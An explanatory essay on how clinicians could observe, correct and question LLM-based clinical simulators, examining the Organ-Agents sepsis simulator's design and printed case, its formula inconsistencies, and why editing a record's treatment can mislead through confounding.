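# Human oversight of clinical simulators built on large language models

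## Simulated patients, language-model agents and what a clinician can oversee

A clinical simulator is a program that generates a patient's future measurements step by step from past measurements and treatments. The resulting sequence, called a trajectory, might give blood pressure and other variables every half hour. Engineers have long built such programs from equations. Some recent ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and divide the work by organ, with separate models forecasting lung function, kidney function and circulation.

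*Organ-Agents* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, with an interface through which a clinician can watch the system's reasoning, step in if needed, and test hypotheses by editing the inputs. Each of these would be a form of human oversight and would need its own kind of evidence. Understanding what that evidence would look like takes a little background in medicine and machine learning.

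### Sepsis and the intensive care unit

Intensive care units attract modelers because they support failing organs with drugs and machines while monitors record heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level around the clock. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Medical world models in healthcare*, that intensive-care databases offer the richest pairing of frequent measurements with documented treatments.

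Sepsis, a common subject for these simulators, is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sepsis*, cite a model-based estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths worldwide in 2021. About 42% of patients treated for sepsis in intensive care die in hospital, according to *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*.

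In sepsis the blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the organs receive too little blood. Besides treating the infection, clinicians have two main ways to restore circulation. They can give intravenous fluid to refill the vessels, or vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten them. International guidelines recommend at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, but *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis* rates the evidence for that volume as weak and lists fluid in the lungs among the harms of giving too much. In the CLOVERS trial, which *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* summarizes, less fluid with earlier vasopressors led to about the same mortality as more fluid. After the first few hours, the clinician therefore has to rely on judgment, and a simulator that could show how the patient would respond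 to each treatment would be very useful.

Studies in this literature often use two severity scores. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function, as *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* explains. Researchers use it to sort patients by severity and to define sepsis as a suspected infection plus a SOFA score of at least 2. APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) combines twelve physiological measurements with age and chronic illness to estimate the risk of death.

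Neither SOFA nor its 2025 update, SOFA-2, predicts death precisely. A standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports an AUROC of 0.77 for SOFA and 0.79 for SOFA-2.

Many simulators learn from a single database, MIMIC-IV, which holds de-identified records from one Boston hospital. The version used for Organ-Agents covers 2008 to 2019 and about 180,000 hospital admissions, of which about 51,000 included intensive care. Besides the single site, Fan and colleagues list two weaknesses in the data. The timing of entries reflects how staff do their paperwork, and sicker patients get more treatment. Charts also record what clinicians suspected. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common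 laboratory tests in two hospitals, which found that for 86% of the tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. A simulator trained on charts therefore learns staff habits as well as patient physiology.

### How a language model continues a chart

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, one fragment at a time. It continues the text a user supplies, called the prompt, which can include data as well as prose. One of the prompts that Chang and colleagues published describes a patient's age, illnesses and drugs, and then lists measurements at half-hour intervals. The row for carbon dioxide pressure in the blood is 46.0, 46.0, 46.0, 33.0, 33.0, 31.0, and the model continues it with 30.0. To build a trajectory, software adds that forecast to the prompt and runs the model again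 for the next half hour, so a bad value at the first step becomes part of the input at the second.

To score the forecasts, researchers compare them with what happened to past patients. The usual measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and the measured values. If a simulator forecasts heart rates of 84 and 88 and the monitor then shows 80 and 90, the errors are 4 and 2, their squares are 16 and 4, and the mean squared error is 10. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. The score means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is a last-value forecast, which repeats the most recent measurement. This can be hard to beat because many vital signs barely change in half an hour.

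Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*, ran that comparison for DT-GPT, a single language model. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained an existing model further on examples of the task. DT-GPT received the first 24 hours of an intensive-care stay from MIMIC-IV as text and forecast the next 24 hours of magnesium, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Their measure was the average absolute error, in units of each variable's standard deviation:

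| Forecasting method | Average error on the three variables |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, a larger general language model without fine-tuning | 0.74 |
| Last-value forecast | 0.73 |
| LightGBM, a conventional statistical learner | 0.60 |
| DT-GPT | 0.59 |

The general model did no better than repeating the last number. Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the fine-tuned model only just beat a conventional method that uses no language. On this evidence, accuracy is a weak reason to prefer a language model. Makarov and colleagues point to other advantages, such as tolerance of gaps and misspellings in the record. Language models are attractive for oversight because a clinician can read and change both the input text and any text the model generates on the way to its forecast.

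Using several agents multiplies the amount of that text. Developers of these simulators use "agent" to mean a language model that has one role, such as forecasting one organ system or summarizing recent trends, and passes its output to other agents. An intermediate output is anything an agent writes between the input and the final forecast (a summary, a list of chosen variables, a confidence score).

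### Kinds of simulator

Equation-based engines are the oldest kind. The UVA/Padova simulator models blood glucose and insulin in a cohort of virtual people with type 1 diabetes, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of animal trials for preclinical testing of automated insulin control. Fan and colleagues stress that this permission is narrow and followed extensive validation against clinical data. Because the parameters of such an engine represent something in the body, an expert can question each one. However, building one requires knowing the equations, and no complete set exists for a patient with sepsis.

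Models trained on patient records use no agents and instead learn from many past patients how measurements tend to follow one another. The review *Medical world models* (2026) uses its title phrase for learned simulators of how a patient's state changes. A related example is Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank study. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can sample a person's possible health history for up to 20 years. Its developers also tested it on 1.9 million Danes without adjusting it. In models of this kind, the patient's state is usually a long list of numbers with no clinical names, so a clinician can inspect little between the input and the forecast. DT-GPT is a borderline case because it is a language model but goes from chart to forecast in one pass, with no agents handing text to one another.

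Simulators built from language-model agents produce readable steps, but using a language model does not guarantee a good simulation. *EHRWorld* (2026) reports that standard language models reproduce a patient's measurements well at a single time point but struggle to update the patient's condition after a treatment. This is a serious weakness in a simulator meant to answer questions about treatments, and *EHRWorld* addresses it with a model built specifically for patient trajectories.

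Agents can also consult a simulator instead of acting as one. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), an agent proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor, queries a separate model trained on patient records for the likely response, and revises the proposal. Before training that agent, the researchers tried the same arrangement with three off-the-shelf language models on 725 past episodes of sepsis. Access to the simulator did not reliably improve the models' decisions. One of them, Gemini-3-Flash, scored worse on every measure with the simulator and a digest of the sepsis guidelines than with neither. These measures are themselves uncertain, because they are estimates from old records of how well a set of decisions would have worked. Whether a simulator improves a physician's decisions would also need to be tested.

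Chatbots that play patients are a different kind of system. Test environments such as AgentClinic stage a consultation in which one language model plays the patient and another plays the doctor. They are useful for testing how a medical chatbot takes a history. But a model invents the patient, and as Fan and colleagues point out, the invented patient need not follow the course of any real disease, so a convincing conversation is not evidence of how blood pressure will change over the next six hours.

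### How close the field is to clinical use

Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026, screened 1,455 records, and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, which requires a learned and tested model of how a patient or a procedure changes over time. The count is approximate because software did much of the screening and they do not claim their review is exhaustive. More than half of the 14 studies were available as preprints. Most work in the field had used only past data, single tasks or preclinical settings, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet establish clinical effectiveness.

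More useful than the verdict is a four-level scale, which the review adopts from earlier work and ties to the evidence each level requires:

- **L1**: forecasting how a patient will do under usual care. This requires tests on patients from other periods and hospitals, and honest estimates of uncertainty.
- **L2**: forecasting under a specified treatment. The forecast must also change in the right direction, and by the right amount, when the treatment changes. Accuracy under the treatments patients actually received does not show this.
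- **L3**: comparing treatments for the same patient. This requires explicit causal assumptions and a check against randomized trials.
- **L4**: using simulated futures to plan care. This requires studies that follow new patients in stages, with safety limits in place.

The levels describe what a program does, not how well it does it. For example, the sepsis agent above is classified as L4 based on retrospective estimates.

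Fan and colleagues describe a proprietary sepsis warning model, a much simpler program than any simulator, that many hospitals had adopted before an external evaluation found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Chang and colleagues plan a randomized trial in which only some physicians will have the team's simulator, with survival and length of stay as outcomes. The trial would provide much stronger evidence than anything now available on whether such a tool helps patients, but it would not show whether the physicians' oversight of the simulator affected the result.

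### Observing, correcting and questioning

In an invented case, a man weighing 80 kg has sepsis from pneumonia and has already received the recommended 2.4 liters of fluid. His mean arterial pressure is 61 mmHg, below the usual target of 65, and he needs more oxygen than he did two hours ago. The clinician can give another half liter of fluid or start norepinephrine. A simulator made of agents is forecasting his next six hours.

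**Observing** means reading the intermediate outputs. Suppose one agent's summary describes his urine output as steady, while the chart shows that it has halved. Observing succeeds if the clinician notices the error. To measure this, researchers could plant known errors and count how many of them clinicians catch with and without the display, and how many sound forecasts they wrongly reject. Even careful observation can fail, because it depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the displayed reasoning reflects what produced the output. Makarov and colleagues warn that DT-GPT's explanations may not be true. Observation can also fail through overreliance, when people accept wrong output that they could have rejected.

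**Correcting** means changing a simulation in progress because something in it looks wrong. For example, the clinician rewrites the line about urine and lets the run continue. The correction succeeds if it reaches the agents downstream and brings the simulated trajectory closer to what then happens to the patient. Researchers can test this on past patients, whose later measurements are on file, provided that they also count the cases where the clinician was wrong and the simulator was right.

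**Questioning** means deliberately editing the input text or data to see how the forecast changes. For example, the clinician adds half a liter of fluid to the treatment list and reruns the simulation, and the forecast pressure after six hours rises from 63 to 68.

The clinician learns different things depending on whether the question is about the program or the patient. If the question is whether, and how strongly, the forecast depends on the fluid record, the clinician needs a correct account of what drives the output and can test it with more edits. But the clinician at this bedside almost certainly wants to know about the patient. This is a counterfactual question about what would have happened to him under a treatment he was not given. To answer it, the simulator has to recover the true treatment effect, so fluid really would have to raise his pressure by about 5 mmHg. A rise in the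 expected direction is not enough, since the clinician could predict that from any textbook. The difference between the two runs may also partly reflect confounding, the distortion that arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome.

By evening the clinician can check the corrected forecast against the chart, but can never check the difference between the two runs, because the man will either get the fluid or not. Typing one line into the same box has moved the clinician from an L1 question to an L3 question on the review's scale.

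## What one published simulator shows its user

A clinician's ability to watch, correct or question Organ-Agents depends on what text the program produces and which of its agents read that text. Chang and colleagues published enough to check much of this, including an appendix that follows one woman's breathing through every agent in turn, with the prompts and outputs printed almost in full. They posted the paper on 20 August 2025, and its public record still listed only that version in September 2025. A revision, or the program's code, could resolve some of the paper's contradictions.

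### Nine organ agents and three helpers

Organ-Agents uses a separate agent to forecast each of nine body systems: respiratory, blood, coagulation, immune, nervous, cardiovascular, liver, kidney, and metabolic and endocrine. Chang and colleagues call these agents Simulators, but "organ agents" is clearer because the whole program is also a simulator. Three more agents support all nine. The Analyzer summarizes recent trends, the Correlator selects measurements from other organs that might improve the forecast, and the Compensator adjusts forecasts that have low confidence scores. All the agents are fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, a freely available language model with about 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

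The choice of variables limits what a user can see or change. The paper's abstract mentions 125 variables, but its table lists 100, including 31 drugs. Some are oddly placed. Lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, is assigned to the coagulation agent, and body temperature to the nervous-system agent. More seriously, the table omits urine output and intravenous fluid, although one of the paper's own tests concerns the timing of fluid. The invented case of the man with pneumonia depended on both. Unless they are among the 25 unlisted variables, a user of Organ-Agents has nowhere to enter them.

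The printed prompts show what each agent receives and what it produces:

| Agent | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Organ agent, first forecast | Description of the patient, the organ's last six values, drug record | Next value of each variable, with a confidence score |
| Analyzer | The organ's last six values, earlier summaries | A trend label for each variable, such as "rise" or "fall" |
| Correlator | The organ's last six values, summaries, drug record, list of candidate variables | A selection of variables from other organs |
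| Organ agent, second forecast | Everything from the first forecast, plus recent values of the selected variables | New values and new confidence scores |
| Compensator | The organ's last six values, the forecast, a log of earlier adjustments | An estimated error for each low-confidence value |

The Analyzer's summary goes into the Correlator's prompt but not the organ agent's. A clinician who corrects a wrong summary therefore changes the forecast only if the correction leads the Correlator to select different variables. Summaries do have some influence on average, since errors rose when the team removed them from the Correlator's prompt. But a clinician would change the forecast more reliably by changing a measurement or the selection itself. Changing a forecast value would also work, from the next half hour on.

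### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the team fine-tuned each organ agent on past intensive-care stays to forecast its own organ's next half hour without information from the other organs. The team trained less than 1% of the parameters by using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it.

The agents also learned to attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each value. During training, the team knew the true next value, so they could calculate the size of the error, d, and train the agent to output e^(−d) as its confidence. A perfect forecast should score 1, and an error of 0.22 should score 0.8, which is the threshold for calling on the Compensator.

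The score therefore estimates the forecast's error, not the probability that the forecast is right. The formula also doesn't specify the error's unit. In raw units, a confidence of 0.88 in a blood pH of 7.32 would mean an expected error of about 0.13, so the true value could be a dangerous 7.19 or a normal 7.45. A confidence of 0.99 in an oxygen pressure would mean an expected error of 0.01 mmHg, which is implausibly small. The team probably scaled each variable by how much it varies between patients, in which case a clinician needs to know the scale to interpret the score. If oxygen pressure had a standard deviation of 50 mmHg, for example, the 0.8 threshold would correspond to an error of about 11 mmHg. The printed outputs do not include this scale.

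In the second stage, the team trained the three helpers. The Correlator learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries choices and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each half-hour step, it selects some outside variables, and software adds their recent values to the organ agent's prompt. The organ agent forecasts once with these values and once without them. The Correlator's reward is the squared error without the values minus the squared error with them. If the first is 0.20 and the second is 0.14, the reward is 0.06. If the outside variables make the forecast worse, the reward is negative.

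A clinician reading the Correlator's selection should know that the reward applies to the selection as a whole, so a useless variable can be selected along with useful ones. The reward also depends only on forecast accuracy, and a variable can improve the forecast either because it acts on the organ or because it tends to be abnormal in sicker patients. Elsewhere in the paper, Chang and colleagues describe the reward as agreement with "clinical expectations", which would be different from accuracy, but they do not define the phrase.

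The team also wanted short selections, partly to make them easier to interpret. Their training formula therefore adds a penalty of 0.015 for each selected variable, alongside a term that encourages the Correlator to keep trying different selections. As printed, the penalty may have no effect. Training calculates how the formula's total would change if each parameter changed slightly, but the penalty counts the variables in a selection the Correlator has already made, and that count stays fixed when the parameters change. A penalty on the probability of selecting each variable would work, and the team's code may well use one.

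The paper does not list the organ agents among those fine-tuned in the second stage, so they seem to have learned to score their confidence using prompts that contained no outside variables. The team would have to check separately whether the scores remain accurate when the prompt contains twenty extra rows of data.

### One patient, ten hours into intensive care

The patient in the appendix is a 53-year-old woman in a cardiac intensive care unit. She weighs 111 kg and has heart failure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease. According to the prompt, she also "resides in the Europe region", which is unlikely for a patient in a Boston hospital. The software that writes the prompts probably turned an ethnicity code into a sentence about where she lives. The mistake is harmless, and a person can catch mistakes like it because the prompt is readable text.

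The prompt contains six readings of each respiratory variable, from 7.5 to 10 hours after admission to the unit. The respiratory agent then forecasts the values at 10.5 hours, first without and then with measurements from other organs:

| Variable | Last value | First forecast (confidence) | Second forecast (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.32 | 7.32 (0.98) | 7.32 (0.88) |
| Carbon dioxide pressure (pCO2), mmHg | 31 | 30 (0.86) | 31 (0.92) |
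| Oxygen pressure (pO2), mmHg | 128 | 120 (0.79) | 128 (0.99) |
| Total carbon dioxide, mmol/L | 17 | 16.5 (0.83) | 17 (0.97) |
| Breaths per minute | 18.5 | 18 (0.92) | 18.5 (1.0) |
| Oxygen saturation, % | 100 | 99.5 (0.83) | 99.5 (0.95) |

The first forecast continues the recent fall in carbon dioxide and oxygen pressure. The second, which also takes the other organs into account, repeats the last measured value for five of the six variables. The appendix does not include the woman's actual values at 10.5 hours, so readers cannot tell which forecast was better.

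Repetition may well have been the right answer, partly because of how the team prepared the data. The recorded blood gas values (the first four rows of the table) change only when someone draws blood. The printed values change at 9 hours and again at 10, which suggests three samples in the whole window. The team filled the gaps by carrying the last result forward. If nobody drew blood in the next half hour, the "true" carbon dioxide pressure on file at 10.5 hours is 31 again, and a forecast that repeats 31 has no error. An agent trained on such data will learn to repeat the last value. The team reduced the influence of filled-in values that were far from a real measurement, which would weaken the effect, but it is hard to say by how much.

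The choice of base model may have contributed to the same effect. When the team compared nine language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the required output format most reliably, but the team marked them down because they tended to vary the forecast even when the patient was stable.

The oxygen pressure is the most interesting row for someone overseeing the simulation. In the first forecast, its confidence was 0.79, just under the threshold, and it was the only value in the table that would have triggered a second look. In the second forecast, the value went back to 128 and the confidence rose to 0.99, which removed the warning. The only new information in the prompt was the Correlator's selection.

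That selection has 23 variables, including total cholesterol, two kinds of cholesterol particle, and triglycerides. Several of the others make sense, such as lactate and creatinine (a marker of kidney function), which both bear on how acidic the blood is, and acidity affects breathing. It is much harder to see what cholesterol could add to a half-hour forecast of breathing. Seventeen of the 23 variables do not change during the window, and many of these are probably a single old result carried forward.

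One stale row, the blood pressure from the arm cuff, could mislead. It is 134/77 in all six columns, with a mean of 90. The pressure from the line in her artery varies from reading to reading, and its last mean is 72.5. A nurse would probably assume that the cuff reading was old and go by the arterial line. The organ agent receives both sets of numbers, and nothing in the prompt marks either as out of date.

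A reader also cannot tell how selective the Correlator was. The paper's table of variables includes 62 measurements from outside the respiratory system, but the printed prompt has a placeholder where the list of candidates should be. The Correlator selected 23 measurements, which could be anywhere from about a third of the candidates to all of them, depending on how many of the 62 had recent results at the hospital. The selection includes all eight coagulation measurements in the table and none from the blood system, whose hemoglobin carries oxygen. To judge the selection, a clinician would need to see what the Correlator left out. The physicians who rated such selections for the team mostly gave them 3 to 5 points out of 5.

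The Analyzer's summaries have problems that anyone can spot. At 4.5 hours the woman's breathing rate "remain[s] stable" at 18.0, yet half an hour later the Analyzer reports a "fall" to 18.0. At 10 hours it labels a change in oxygen saturation from 99% to 100% a "rise", with nothing to show that this matters less than the earlier "fall" in carbon dioxide pressure from 46 to 33. The most worrying label comes at 4.5 hours, when her oxygen saturation "remain[s] stable" at 86.5%. That is low enough to alarm most clinicians, but a person skimming for words like "fall" would miss it.

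The drug record is harder to interpret. It consists of pairs of numbers, apparently a time and a dose:

- Propofol, a sedative: 35 at time 9.
- Epinephrine, which supports the heart and blood pressure: 0.028 at time 9 and 0.038 at time 14.
- Phenylephrine, a vasopressor: 1.2 at time 10, 1.0 at time 11 and 1.4 at time 12.

The doses and times have no units. If the times are in hours, three of the six entries come after the moment the agent is forecasting. The agent would then have future information that helps its forecast, since staff raise a vasopressor when they see the pressure drop. If the times count half-hour steps, the last entry falls at about 7 hours and the whole record predates the window. The second reading seems more likely because all six times are whole numbers. The paper also appears to mix up hours and steps elsewhere, since it gives the best input window as six hours in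 one-hour steps, while the printed window has six values half an hour apart. However, Chang and colleagues describe the drug times as aligned with the window, which fits neither reading well.

This ambiguity makes the input hard to edit correctly. Suppose a clinician wants to know what would happen if the woman received more phenylephrine now, at 10 hours. The clinician would need to type 10 if the program counts in hours, or 20 if it counts in half-hour steps. Typing 10 when the program counts in steps would place the dose five hours in the past. The program would accept either entry and produce a normal-looking forecast. The record also has no stop times, so it is unclear whether the epinephrine is still running.

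### How to read a "residual"

The Compensator is meant to keep small errors from building up over a run. For each variable with a confidence below 0.8, it estimates the error in the forecast, which the paper calls the residual, and the program then shifts the forecast by that amount. A clinician who sees a residual of −2.0 beside a forecast of 33 can't tell from the paper whether the program will change the forecast to 31 or to 35, because the paper supports both readings.

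Chang and colleagues train the Compensator to minimize (ê − MSE)², where ê is its output and MSE is the squared error of the forecast. The best possible output under this formula is the squared error itself, which doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. Suppose the forecast is 33. If the measured value turns out to be 31, the forecast was 2 too high and the squared error is 4. If the measured value is 35, the forecast was 2 too low and the squared error is still 4. The Compensator should output 4 in both cases, although the forecast needs to be lowered in the first case and raised in the second.

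The paper then uses this number in two incompatible ways. Equation 6 adds it to the forecast, which gives 37. Algorithm 1, a step-by-step listing of the same procedure, subtracts it, which gives 29:

| Measured value | Error of the original forecast (33) | Error after adding 4 (37) | Error after subtracting 4 (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 35 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In this example the adjustment either triples the error or leaves it the same size. It can help when errors are below 1, as they often would be on a scaled variable. An error of 0.5 leads to a shift of 0.25, which halves the error if the shift is in the right direction and increases it by half if it is not. But the Compensator cannot determine the right direction from the formula.

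The program probably does not use the formula as published. The Compensator's prompt includes a log of earlier residuals for this patient, and the entries for carbon dioxide pressure include −2.0 and 0.5. A squared error cannot be negative, so the team most likely trained the agent on ordinary signed errors and wrote the formula incorrectly. The method would then make sense, but the clinician still would not know how to read the sign. A residual can mean the measured value minus the forecast, which the program should add to the forecast, or the forecast minus the measured value, which the program should subtract from it. Equation 6 fits the first meaning and Algorithm 1 fits the second.

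Until the developers settle this, a clinician should treat a residual only as a sign that the forecast had a low confidence score, and compare the values before and after the adjustment to see which way it went. In the woman's case there is nothing to compare, because all six confidence scores in the second forecast are above 0.8 and the Compensator therefore returned "null" for every variable. A "null" means that the organ agent gave its own forecast a high score, not that the Compensator checked the value and found no error. If the organ agent gives a wrong forecast a high score, the Compensator will not correct it.

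### What the paper claims for its interface

The paper describes the user interface in three short paragraphs and one screenshot, Figure D12. A user uploads the patient's description, past measurements and treatments, and can also supply variables from other organs. The program then runs the agents automatically, one after another. It plots the forecasts next to the past measurements, highlights the simulated values, and displays their confidence scores.

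Chang and colleagues make the three claims about oversight in two generally worded sentences. They write that the interface "supports transparent observation of system reasoning" and that users could edit the inputs to explore, for instance, how a patient might respond to a treatment. They report no case of a clinician correcting a run or testing a hypothesis with it. The physicians in the study rated finished output. The claims may still be true, but they describe what the designers intended, and nobody has yet measured whether the interface works that way.

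A clinician at the bedside could not read everything the simulator produces. In the team's tests, a simulation runs for 12 hours, or 24 half-hour steps, with nine organs at each step. If the organ agent and all three helpers run every time, a single simulation produces 864 pieces of text. Some of these will be short, and the Compensator often has nothing to do, but one Correlator selection can add 23 rows of numbers. The interface would have to draw attention to the few outputs that need checking. The confidence score is the only obvious way to pick them out, but in the printed case it rose to 0.99 just as the forecast turned into a copy of the last reading.

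To make corrections, a user needs to be able to pause the run, or at least change an intermediate output and restart from there. The description mentions neither. It does mention an option to upload variables from other organs, which might let a clinician replace the Correlator's selection with a better one, for example by dropping the cholesterol and the old cuff readings. This would give the clinician real control over what reaches the organ agent. The paper does not explain what happens to the Correlator's own selection when a user supplies one.

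The evidence is strongest that users can edit the simulator's inputs. The prompts are plain text with treatments in their own block, so anyone who can edit that block can rerun the simulation with different treatments. This does not establish what the new forecast would mean for the patient.

The team's planned work includes real-time clinical feedback, training with physicians in the loop, and better estimates of uncertainty, which suggests that they consider some of this unfinished.

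### Tracing an error to an agent

The best argument for Organ-Agents as an oversight tool is its modular design. Chang and colleagues contrast it with black-box models that go straight from input to forecast, and argue that users can trace its outputs to a particular part of the body. When a forecast looks wrong, the user can check whether the Analyzer mislabeled a trend, the Correlator chose irrelevant variables, or the organ agent made a poor forecast from good information. Developers could then retrain only the part at fault.

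The printed case supports this argument to some extent. An outsider who has only the paper can see the stale cuff pressure, the contradictory "fall" and the lost warning about oxygen. A single-pass model such as DT-GPT would have given the outsider none of these clues. The outsider can also compare the prompts for the first and second forecasts, which are identical except for the Correlator's block. If the organ agent's parameters are also the same, that block moved the oxygen forecast from 120 to 128. The main alternative explanation is random variation between runs, and repeating each run a few times could rule it out.

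But tracing an error to an agent does not explain it. In their discussion, Chang and colleagues mention "localized rationales" from individual organ systems, such as one linking low blood volume to reduced blood flow through the kidneys. The printed prompts include no request for a rationale, and the printed outputs contain none. A user can see that the respiratory agent received 23 outside variables and forecast an oxygen pressure of 128, but not how it got from one to the other, because that step takes place inside a model with 8 billion parameters. The promise of separate retraining is also a little uncertain, because one passage in the paper describes fine-tuning all the organ agents jointly and another describes leaving out samples from other organs.

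Liang and Chen (2026), who built a rival system called PhysioCircuit, make a related criticism in *Physiology as Topology*. They object that the physiology in Organ-Agents "lives in weights", meaning the trained parameters, so a user cannot edit any link between organs while the program is running. In PhysioCircuit, experts write each link on a card that names the two organs, the direction of the effect and the delay. One card describes how bile flowing back from the gallbladder injures the stomach. A user can delete that card and rerun the case to see what the simulation does without it.

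Liang and Chen base their criticism on a reading of the Organ-Agents paper. They compared PhysioCircuit with twelve other methods but not with Organ-Agents, so their results don't show which of the two forecasts better or is easier to oversee. Their description is also slightly too harsh, because the Correlator's selection is a kind of link between organs, and a user who can supply a different selection can change it. But the distinction holds, because deleting arterial pressure from the respiratory agent's prompt only withholds a row of numbers. Whatever the agent has learned about how blood pressure and breathing affect each other stays in its parameters, where the user can't read it or switch it off.

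## What changing an input can and cannot show about a treatment

In the invented case of the man with pneumonia, the clinician adds half a liter of fluid to the record and the forecast blood pressure rises by 5 mmHg. The clinician might be asking any of three things:

- **Forecast:** What does the simulator predict for a record that includes the extra fluid?
- **Average effect:** How would patients with records like his do if clinicians gave all of them the fluid, compared with giving it to none of them?
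- **Counterfactual:** Suppose he does not get the fluid and his pressure falls. What would his pressure have been if he had?

Rerunning the simulator answers the forecast question, apart from random variation between runs. It answers the question about the average effect only under conditions that hospital records often fail to meet. Even a perfect trial cannot reveal the counterfactual. The clinician does not need it before the decision, however, because the average effect among patients who closely resemble this man is enough to choose a treatment.

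### How a helpful treatment can look harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients with an infection, half of them severely ill. The staff give a drug to most of the severe patients and to few of the mild ones:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Mild | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
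| All | 50 | 17 (34%) | 50 | 13 (26%) |

Within each group, mortality is 10 points lower with the drug. Over all 100 patients, though, the treated die more often, because the staff gave the drug mainly to people who were already likely to die (confounding). If the patients within each group are otherwise alike, treating everyone would lead to 25 deaths and treating no one to 35.

Suppose the records leave out severity. A model trained on them will learn that treated patients have a 34% risk of death and untreated patients a 26% risk. Both forecasts are accurate, and the model would score well on next year's patients as long as the staff kept choosing whom to treat in the same way. But a user who adds the drug to a patient's record will see the predicted risk rise by 8 percentage points, when giving the drug would lower the actual risk by 10. Training on more records in the same proportions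 would not correct this error.

The correct and incorrect calculations differ only in how many severe patients they assume:

- P(death | treated), the risk among patients whom the staff chose to treat: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%
- P(death | do(treated)), the risk if the staff treated everyone regardless of severity: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Of the 50 treated patients, 40 were severely ill, so in these records the drug is a sign of severe illness. When a user adds the drug to the input, the model in effect forecasts for a patient with an 80% chance of being severely ill. The real patient's chance is still 50%, because editing the input doesn't change how ill the patient is.

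*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that any model that continues a sequence can make this error. Suppose one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that list only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so in every record the open box contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. The "do" calculation corrects this by not counting a choice made without knowing where the prize is as evidence of its location. The paper also shows that the error disappears if the model can observe the prize's location.

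A fuller chart should therefore reduce the problem. Intensive-care records contain much of what worries staff, such as lactate and blood pressure, so a real simulator should make smaller errors than a model with no information about severity. But staff also act on things nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks. They also give fluid when urine output drops, and the published variables for Organ-Agents would not show that drop.

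Separating treatments from other inputs helps less than one might hope. Fan and colleagues observe that generative models of health records usually put treatments in the same stream as outcomes, whereas Organ-Agents gives drugs their own block. But its agents still learned to make predictions from that block using data on patients whose drugs had been chosen by staff.

A language model may also fill in details that the prompt leaves open, and these can change with the input being tested. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, measured this with simulated shoppers. They gave GPT-4o mini prices for 40 grocery products, at 11 levels from zero to twice the normal price, and asked it for other facts about the situation. When the price was higher, the model's answers also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing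 product, and a longer shelf life. Simulated demand rose with price before it fell, whereas in a similar survey of about 1,000 people, demand fell as prices rose.

Adding demographic details to the prompt helped only partly, but explaining the experiment's design in the prompt improved the results for every model that Gui and Toubia tested. It is unclear whether explaining the design would also help a simulator fine-tuned on charts, which rarely record why a patient got a drug.

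Even a simulator that got every average right could not show what would have happened to one patient under the other treatment. Of 100 severe patients like those in the table, 50 would die without the drug and 40 with it. The drug might save 10 people and harm no one, or it might save all 50 who would otherwise have died and kill 40 of the other 50. A trial would find the same two death rates either way, because no patient can be in both arms. If a severe patient has died without the drug, the chance that it would have saved him is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second. Death rates alone cannot make either case more plausible, though knowledge of how the drug works may make one much more plausible.

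### Impossible histories

Some edits create a record that a real patient would be unlikely to have. The woman in the Organ-Agents appendix received the vasopressor phenylephrine, and her last mean arterial pressure was 72.5 mmHg. A user who wanted to know whether she needed the drug might delete it from the record, but the prompt would still contain the pressures that the drug had probably helped to raise. The edited record would describe a woman who maintained a pressure of 72.5 without phenylephrine. She would look healthier than the real patient, so the simulator would tend to forecast that she does well without it.

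Adding a past treatment has the opposite effect. Suppose a user adds to the record of the man with pneumonia an extra half liter of fluid two hours ago, but leaves his pressure at 61. The record now describes a patient who failed to respond to fluid, so the simulator may well forecast a worse course for him, which would make fluid look harmful.

The simplest way to avoid this is to edit only treatments that begin at the moment of the forecast, because no later measurements exist to conflict with them. A user could also go back to a point before the old treatment and let the simulator generate everything after it, but this discards what the later measurements revealed about the patient. If the woman's pressure had responded unusually strongly to phenylephrine, a good counterfactual would keep that information and remove only the drug's effect, but a program that just continues a chart cannot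 separate the two.

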